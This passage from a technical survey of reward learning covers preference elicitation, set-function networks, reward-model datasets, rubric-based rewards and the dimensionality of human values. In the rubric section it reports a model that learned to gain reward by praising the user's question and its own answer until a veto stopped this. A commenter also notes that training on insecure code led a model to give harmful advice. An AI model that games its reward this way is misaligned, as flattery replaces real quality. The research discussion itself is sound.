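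They also state a guarantee that the student's true reward minimizes the training loss if the language model is right more than half the time. The proof requires the penalties for the two possible answers to add up to a constant. This holds for q = 1 but not for q = 0.3, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments. The proof also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be wrong, but Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues observed more errors when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs.

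Simulated answers with independent errors show how much accuracy the method needs in practice.

| Share of correct answers | Change in the value of the student's schedule |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | −14.2% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 70% | +26.5% |

Answers that were right only 55% of the time did more harm than good. Answers with 70% accuracy produced a 26.5% gain, while the real language model produced a 19.3% gain despite being right 72% of the time. This suggests that the language model's mistakes were more damaging than independent mistakes, although the margin of error on the 19.3% figure is wide.

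The program uses double Thompson sampling to ask about what is still uncertain. It trains ten monotone-value networks from different starting weights, draws one at random and takes the schedule that network rates highest, then draws again for the second schedule. An answer will help when the networks' top schedules differ, because the data haven't yet settled which is best. Once all ten networks rate the same schedule highest, they show no uncertainty about the best choice, even if their ratings of thousands of worse schedules differ. Three other ways to pick questions, including random choice, improved schedules by only 10–11%.

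### A better choice from a poor reward

The 19.3% gain is relative to the schedule the student would have received from the form alone, with unlimited seats in every course. In the same simulation, 20 comparisons answered by the student produced a gain of 14.2%. The language model did at least as well with less work for the student, but it gave 15 times as many answers. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 12.8% to 25.8%, so the difference may be due to chance. The student's schedule improved in 74% of cases and got worse in the other 26%.

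The learned reward improved much less than the schedules suggest. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues measured how well it ranked schedules with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.39, which means the share of pairs in the right order rose from 63% to 69%. Among the best tenth of schedules, that share rose from 56% to 64%. Even after they allowed for a constant error in all the values, the final reward explained only 22% of the variation in what schedules were worth.

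Such a reward would fail if judged on prediction or recovery, but the choice depends only on which schedule ranks first. A student who overrates one course on the form may receive a schedule built around it. Correcting that value can lead to a much better schedule while leaving most of the ranking unchanged. The 19.3% improvement doesn't show how close the new schedule is to the best one.

The language model could also get a comparison right while getting the interactions wrong. In one answer that Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues present as correct, it listed the same two courses as both complements and substitutes. They report that a small trial with OpenAI's o1 exceeded 80% accuracy before they stopped it because of its cost, so this approach can do better than 72%.

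But a better model can't supply preferences that a student leaves out of the description. In these tests, another language model wrote the descriptions from a complete list of the simulated student's complements and substitutes, with instructions to "leave nothing out". When the target length was about 180 words, the gain fell to 10%. At about 80 words it fell to 7%, which was not statistically significant. One of the short descriptions mentions no interactions at all. Real students may well write like that, given how few adjustments they reported in the Wharton laboratory.

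### Richer answers about sets

A simulated respondent can also answer questions that would be hard for people. *Deep Submodular Peripteral Networks* (Bhatt, Das and Bilmes, 2024) uses graded comparisons, in which the respondent says which of two sets is better and by how much. Exact grades can be as informative as value queries, because comparing a set with the empty set would reveal the set's value.

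The network scores sets of items such as images. It turns each image into a list of non-negative features and adds up these lists over the set. Further layers combine the totals using non-negative weights and functions with diminishing slopes, such as the square root and the logarithm. The resulting score is always submodular, and adding an item never lowers it. There is therefore no need to test for submodularity afterwards, which can take exponentially many queries. Because the network works from features, it can score sets of images that were not in its training data, whereas a model with one number per outcome can't score a new outcome.

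A network whose functions have diminishing slopes can represent additive rewards and substitutes but not complements, because those functions rise fastest at the start. In the monotone-value network, φ is flat at first, so it can delay a reward until several outcomes are present.

For training, let Δ be the respondent's stated difference between two sets and δ the difference in the learned reward. The basic penalty is

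|Δ| ln(1 + e^(1 − δ/Δ)).

If Δ is 2, the penalty is 4.3 when the learned difference δ is −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign. The penalty falls to 1.4 when δ is 2 and to 0.6 when δ is 4. Because it keeps falling even after δ exceeds Δ, it encourages clear separation in the right direction more than an exact match to Δ. The full version adds settings for smoothness and near-ties, and terms that teach the network to treat altered copies of an image as redundant.

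The simulated respondent scored a set of images by how well it represented a whole collection. It measured how similar each image in the collection was to the closest match in the set, then added up these similarities. Bhatt and colleagues trained the network on pairs of sets with up to 100 images each. Some pairs came from random draws and clustering, and others included sets that the network rated highly at the time. They then used greedy search to pick sets from new images. The table shows results for sets of 100 images picked from 100 types of image. The reward is a percentage of what greedy search achieves with the true reward. The accuracy is that of a simple image classifier trained on 100 images picked from a collection with many duplicates.

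| Learned reward | True reward of the chosen set | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 92% | 67.8% |
| Without sets chosen during training | 83% | 47.7% |
| Without learned image features | 71% | 39.1% |
| Deep Sets, with no submodular constraint | 56% | 9.2% |
| Set Transformer, with no submodular constraint | 34% | 13.8% |

As in Course Match, asking about bundles that the model currently favours made a large difference. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the poor results of the unconstrained networks to the greedy search, which has no guarantee when the reward isn't submodular. But the constraint was certain to suit this respondent, because the true reward was submodular. The test therefore doesn't show whether the constraint would help or hurt with people who value some things more in combination.

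A respondent can also answer by choosing their favourite subset of a menu. With ten options, one choice shows that the chosen subset is at least as good as the 1,023 others. Özcan, Shi and Ioannidis (2024), in *Learning Set Functions with Implicit Differentiation*, learn from these choices without assuming submodularity. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by making the chance of choosing a subset proportional to e raised to its reward. Computing that chance exactly requires adding up a term for every subset, so they approximate it by giving each option its own probability of being chosen and updating these probabilities until they stop changing.

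Özcan and colleagues prove that the updates settle on a single answer if every reward is smaller in absolute value than 1 divided by the number of options. For 20 options, all rewards must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The best subset is then at most 11% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so the guarantee covers only people who choose almost at random.

### Interactions the designers wrote in

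These simulated respondents have only the interactions their designers gave them. The image-scoring respondent has no complements. The simulated students have some, but a model with only pairwise interactions captures almost everything that matters about them. In the auctions, complements follow rules based on factors such as how close two regions are. A method can do well on such respondents without being able to find an interaction nobody anticipated.

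For example, suppose a student values five finance courses at 40 each and every other course at 60. Taking all five finance courses also earns a certificate worth another 200, but the student forgets to mention it. The finance schedule's true value is 400, while five other courses are worth 300. But the program, using only the form, would value the finance schedule at 200, lower than any other set of five courses. Insertion sort takes its questions from the top of the predicted ranking, so ten comparisons would almost certainly not include the finance schedule. Nothing in a description that omits the certificate would lead a language model to prefer it either.

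The simulations could include respondents like this student. Weissteiner and colleagues suggest generating respondents from monotone-value networks with random weights, which can produce any pattern of complements and substitutes as long as adding to a bundle never makes it worse. Raising the upper limit of φ makes complements more common, and lowering it makes substitutes more common. These respondents would test a method on interactions its designers hadn't planned, but Weissteiner and colleagues leave open how closely the respondents would resemble real people.

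## Reward models in use

Most reward models for language models place no stated restriction on interactions. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number. They then adjust the weights to maximize the probability of people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical design.

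A response is a bundle of qualities that often interact. For example, a confident tone improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one worse. Correctness and confidence are therefore complements, which a weighted sum of the two cannot represent. A network that scores the whole response can represent this interaction, and interactions among any number of qualities, because the effect of a confident sentence on the score can depend on everything else in the text.

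A network this flexible can learn from limited data only if training favours rewards like people's own, and that bias comes mainly from pretraining. Each answer to a comparison supplies at most one bit, so 26 million answers supply at most about 3 megabytes, far less than the 8 gigabytes that a model with eight billion weights takes up at one byte per weight.

Experiments that hold the comparisons fixed and change the starting model support this. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on the same 26 million pairs. Across seven benchmarks, the one that started from the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8%, and the one that started from a Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 79.3%. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that a model trained only on votes from a mathematics forum predicted general human preferences about as well as one trained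 on votes from a whole network of forums. The mathematics votes can't have taught it much about good conversation, so most of that knowledge was probably already in the starting model.

Pretraining does not guarantee that a model has learned any particular interaction between outcomes. The model has presumably read many complaints about confident mistakes, but it may have read nothing about a combination that matters to only one person or company.

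### The size of preference datasets

Open datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to tens of millions. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces one of the newest and smallest, with 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents. Users spent between one and ten minutes trying out both sites before voting. Forum votes and AI labels make much larger datasets possible. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit, counting a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score.

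| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | Users of a public website |
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | Trained annotators |
| Skywork Reward Preference | 80,000 | Existing datasets, filtered by rules and by people |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 86,000 | Human annotators |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | Language models |
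| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | Reddit votes |
| StackExchange pairs for WorldPM | 15 million | Forum votes |
| SynPref-40M | 40 million | Mostly language models, with human guidance |

The earlier formula for random comparisons gives a rough estimate of how many are needed, although it assumes answers without mistakes and leaves out a constant. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, 6,858 comparisons are enough to learn all pair terms among 25 yes-or-no qualities. The 26 million curated pairs in SynPref-40M are enough to learn every possible interaction among 20 qualities but not 21, and real responses differ in far more than 20 ways.

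Many new reward models are still trained on modest datasets. *RightDiff* (2026) starts from a pool of about 109,000 public pairs and trains on 55,000 of them. For the last 5,000, it keeps only pairs that an earlier version of the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts, since the model improves little by training on pairs it always gets right.

### What more comparisons add

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, and tested them on three kinds of comparison. When one response contained a planted error or was off topic, every model improved steadily with more data. When one response was objectively correct, as in mathematics or programming, the largest model improved on every test, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. When the choice was a matter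 of taste, more data did not help any of the models.

The researchers suggest that the tests of taste partly measure style. Some annotators favour long, heavily formatted responses, while the models relied less on style as training went on. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more data still brought no improvement, which they leave as an open question.

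Their results on length suggest how such a model learns interactions. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the forum preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs where it preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then improved slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The model seems to have learned quickly that longer answers are usually better, and to have spent most of its training on the exceptions. Some exceptions may be interactions, such as extra length that helps only if it is relevant. Others may come from separate qualities, such as correctness, that outweigh length.

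Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the quality of the answers mattered more than their number. In an early version of their dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model. A model with eight billion weights, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of that version), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion weights.

People and language models shared the work of checking the pairs. People labelled a small set, and the program compared their labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on the data so far. It then searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs, taking up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer for those it got confidently right. Language models labelled these, using the closest human-labelled pairs as examples. This is a form of active learning in which the program selects from existing pairs rather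 than writing new ones.

How carefully people compared the responses also made a difference. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised an average score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Data from annotators who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI tools raised the same starting score by 3.2 points. In a separate experiment, pairs that had failed quality checks were added to the training data with the preferred response switched. This raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original preferences were recorded incorrectly.

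Prediction scores don't show how much better a language model becomes. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues described earlier, the language model's improvement grew very slowly with the number of comparisons. This pattern also held with larger reward models and with noisy answers, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Aouad and colleagues have not tested it with people.

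In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2025) study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove a bound on the method's errors that depends on the number of samples and the diversity of the values, and conclude that a diverse set of values is hard to learn well.

### Weighted sums

Some developers do restrict the reward, usually by scoring several qualities separately and adding the results:

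r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where r_k is the score for quality k and w_k is its weight. The scores may come from separate reward models or from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this sum the standard formulation for rubrics.

The sum allows no interactions between criteria, but a single criterion can contain one. For example, "Gives the right answer and justifies it" is a pair term written in words. A rubric's author can therefore express any interaction they think of by adding a criterion for it.

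If a rubric's author supplies the criteria and weights, nobody has to answer comparisons to find them, although somebody has to judge whether each response meets each criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these judgments determine which of two responses scores higher, but that knowing which response is better doesn't reveal which criteria it met. With ten criteria, judging one response on all of them gives up to ten bits, while a comparison gives at most one.

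A weighted sum of rubric criteria can rank responses differently from how the rubric's author intended. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into categories and instructs the language model that writes the rubric to treat a criterion as essential if leaving it out "invalidates the response". Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, which is essential, 3 each for explaining the reasoning and listing side effects, and 1 for clear style. A response with the wrong dose that meets every other criterion scores 7, which is higher than the 5 for a response that gives only the right dose.

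Raising the weight of the dose to 8 would put these two in the right order. But a response with the wrong dose would still gain points in the sum for clear style, though the instruction implies it is worth nothing.

### Sums that act like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early remedy for responses that make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. They call a response good on a property, such as helpfulness, if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this is σ(r_i − r_i^ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_i^ref is the reference response's reward. They add the logarithms of these chances:

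u = ln σ(r₁ − r₁^ref) + … + ln σ(r_K − r_K^ref).

If the judgments of different properties are independent, the chance that the response is good on all of them is the product of the chances for each one, and u is the logarithm of that product.

In their example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties. Another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their ordinary rewards add up to the same total, because the second response's excellent score on one property makes up for its mediocre score on the other. The first response has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second has about a 45% chance, so the new formula favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

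Despite the "and", this reward has no interactions between the properties. Suppose each of two properties has a 90% chance of being judged good if its feature is present and a 30% chance if it is absent. The chance that both are good is 81% with both features, 27% with only one and 9% with neither. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.81 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36, so the features are complements. On the logarithmic scale used in u, the interaction is zero. The two scales rank the bundles identically, as in the earlier examples with logarithms. The formula favours balance because each property has diminishing returns, but it can't score confidence as good in a correct answer and bad in a wrong one.

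Wang, Nagpal and colleagues say they need the independence assumption because separate rewards give the chance that a response is good on each of two properties, but the chance that it is good on both may depend on how the properties interact. If each chance is 50%, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 50%, and assuming independence sets it at 25%.

The experiments tested the formula with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the same amount of change from the original language model, training on the sum of transformed rewards improved both properties more often than training on the ordinary sum, as judged by another model rather than a person. The transformation also helped when training on one property at a time, partly by reducing over-optimization. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining the rewards as a logical "and".

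### Vetoes, saturation and pairwise terms

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weighted sum and lists several ways to go beyond it. A veto cancels the whole reward if a response fails a critical check. Saturation reduces the benefit of further improvement on one criterion. Pairwise terms let two criteria strengthen or weaken each other. The main text describes these without formulas.

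*CARE* (2026) gives an explicit formula for a veto:

r_veto = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_v,

where r is the ordinary rubric score and each s is 1 if the response passes a check and 0 if it fails. With the right dose as a check, the medical response that gets the dose wrong scores 0, however well it does otherwise.

Vetoes can create high-order interactions with few parameters. If a reward has ten criteria, and each counts only when the response passes five separate checks, the reward has ten terms of order 6. A model limited to pairs or triples could not represent it. If we describe responses by the checks they fail instead of those they pass, the same reward has 320 terms.

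A saturating criterion could contribute w_k min(r_k, c), so improvement above c adds no reward. Capping each criterion separately creates no interactions between them, and for a yes-or-no criterion it only changes the weight. Capping the total of several criteria would make them substitutes.

*Focal Reward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria on which responses still have room to improve. It proves that differences between responses' scores do not show how much room remains, because two sets of scores can have the same differences but different levels. Measuring this kind of saturation therefore requires actual scores as well as comparisons.

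The usual pairwise formula adds a term w_kl r_k r_l for each pair of criteria. It can express any pair of complements or substitutes, but not interactions among three or more criteria unless the criteria already contain them. Ten criteria have 45 pairs, so someone must set 45 more weights or collect enough comparisons to learn them.

Huang and colleagues trained a language model with more than 10,000 rubrics and just over 5,000 training examples. Its average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The largest gain was 13 points, but the model lost about 2 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the same model independently and also found better open-ended writing but worse instruction following.

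These results support the use of rubrics, but not any particular way of combining criteria, because Huang and colleagues do not compare versions with and without saturation or pairwise terms. Early in training, the model learned to collect points by praising the user's question and its own answer. They report that the veto, which gave such responses a score of zero, prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for this improvement.

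### Mixtures of a few base rewards

A reward model for individual users has to learn from far fewer answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few base rewards:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ_j a base reward and λ_ij the weight that user i gives it. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same idea, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends it to separate what users share from what they disagree about.

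Each base reward comes from a neural network that takes the whole response as input, so it can contain interactions of any order. But the interactions in a user's reward can only be mixtures of those in the base rewards. If humour and brevity are not complements in any base reward, no choice of weights can make them complements for a user who thinks they are.

Shenfeld and colleagues learn the base rewards from many users' answers about the same pairs of responses. For a new user, they fit only the J weights, using logistic regression. They choose each question to reduce the uncertainty about these weights as much as possible. Fifteen answers to questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions.

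One test used language models to simulate answers from users with different backgrounds. After giving 10 answers, simulated users preferred the personalized response to the standard one 80.2% of the time. When the response was instead personalized using instructions that the real users had written for a language model, the figure was 61.9%. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards brought little further improvement.

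They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons for training and 15 for testing. The volunteers preferred personalized responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The base rewards came from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a taste for short or formal answers. The study therefore shows that a few comparisons can capture some broad differences in style, but it does not test whether they can capture a person's unusual combinations of preferences.

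Ten answers are enough only because most of the learning has already happened, using 8,400 answers from 84 simulated users (100 each). Shenfeld and colleagues note that most existing datasets can't replace these simulations because they rarely contain several people's answers about the same pair.

A robotics method uses a different restriction, and people are asked about interactions directly. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, consider a robot that should keep away from a stove only when it is hot. Their reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the stove, but the robot's surroundings can change each feature's value. This allows heat and distance to interact without allowing every feature to interact with every other.

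To teach the robot the effect of heat, people compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects the stove. Because the question concerns one feature, the answer doesn't depend on how much the person cares about other features. In simulations, methods that learned such effects from ordinary comparisons needed ten times as many later comparisons to reach the same accuracy. The simulated users' rewards had exactly the form that this method assumes, which favoured it. In a study with 12 people, participants could teach the robot their own preferences in this way.

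### Groups of responses

Someone who asks for five names for a bakery wants five different names. Only a set of names can have variety, so the value of variety belongs to the set. If two nearly identical names are worth 5 each on their own and 5.5 together, their interaction is 5.5 − 10 = −4.5.

Comparisons between single responses can't reveal an interaction between two names, however many people answer them. The interaction affects only the rewards of sets that contain both names, so learning it requires comparisons between groups. Sixty-four candidate names form 635,376 groups of four.

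Common training methods sample responses in groups but score each response separately. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe one such method, group relative policy optimization, which generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains two copies of the best response, both receive the highest score, although the second copy adds nothing for a user who will see the whole group.

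Methods from earlier sections could fill this gap. If a group's value is the total weight of the distinct ideas in it, the reward is a coverage function, and the earlier results on prediction and greedy search apply. The networks that learned to select varied images from graded comparisons could also be used. The sushi menus show a risk in pooling answers from different people. A varied menu may be valuable because people like different items, even if no individual cares about variety.

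### Are values low-dimensional?

The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only if a few dimensions account for them. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a few simple channels so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. On this view, human values are inconsistent because of this compression. The essay treats the inconsistency as a hopeful sign, since compressed values are easier to learn.

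The argument relies on a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning a reward from demonstrations, in which an expert shows what to do. If the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε is the permitted loss, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ determines how far ahead consequences matter. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives the following numbers.

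| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay rounds the last figure to 20 billion and concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless. But the bound only gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so fewer might also be enough. The long horizon and the permitted loss together contribute a factor of a million to the 20 billion. For bundles with 1,000 known features, the earlier estimate for noisy answers is about 16,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.5.

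A thousand features is also a modest idea of complexity, since an unrestricted reward over just ten outcomes has more than that.

As a test, the essay proposes asking people to compare options that involve their values, and measuring how well a model predicts their further answers as the number of comparisons grows. If values have about ten dimensions, its predictions should improve much more slowly after about 150 comparisons. The estimate for noisy answers gives a similar number, 160, for ten features.

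A bend in the curve would show that a few dimensions predict most answers, but the others could still matter. With the ten-part machine, predictions from random comparisons would stop improving once the learner knew the value of each single outcome, even though it had not learned the machine's value. Accuracy can also level off because people disagree or answer carelessly. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, using more than six base rewards helped only slightly, which fits the essay's prediction, but the answers in those tests came from language models rather than people.

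A commenter on the essay adds that a language model trained to write insecure code may also start to give harmful medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal representation often control all of this behaviour, which suggests that the model places many moral judgments on a single scale.

Another commenter objects that a concept is not simple just because a trained model represents it with one direction. The model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works because the rest of the network already contains what the model knows about elephants. Similarly, a direction for goodness marks where something falls on a scale the model has already learned, and the direction's size does not show how much data the model needed to learn that scale.

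The first commenter largely accepts this and suggests that the concept itself is stored in the network's weights. For a model with eight billion weights, that limits its size to about 8 gigabytes, most of which must hold other knowledge. The first commenter still expects fewer than ten dimensions to account for most of the variation in people's moral judgments.

Both commenters can be right because they are counting different things. The number of comparisons needed to adjust a trained model depends on how many directions people's preferences vary along, which may be few. Learning what those directions mean can take an enormous amount of data, but pretraining has already supplied it. If a valuable combination of outcomes doesn't lie along any of these directions, this advantage disappears, and the learner needs comparisons that include the combination itself.
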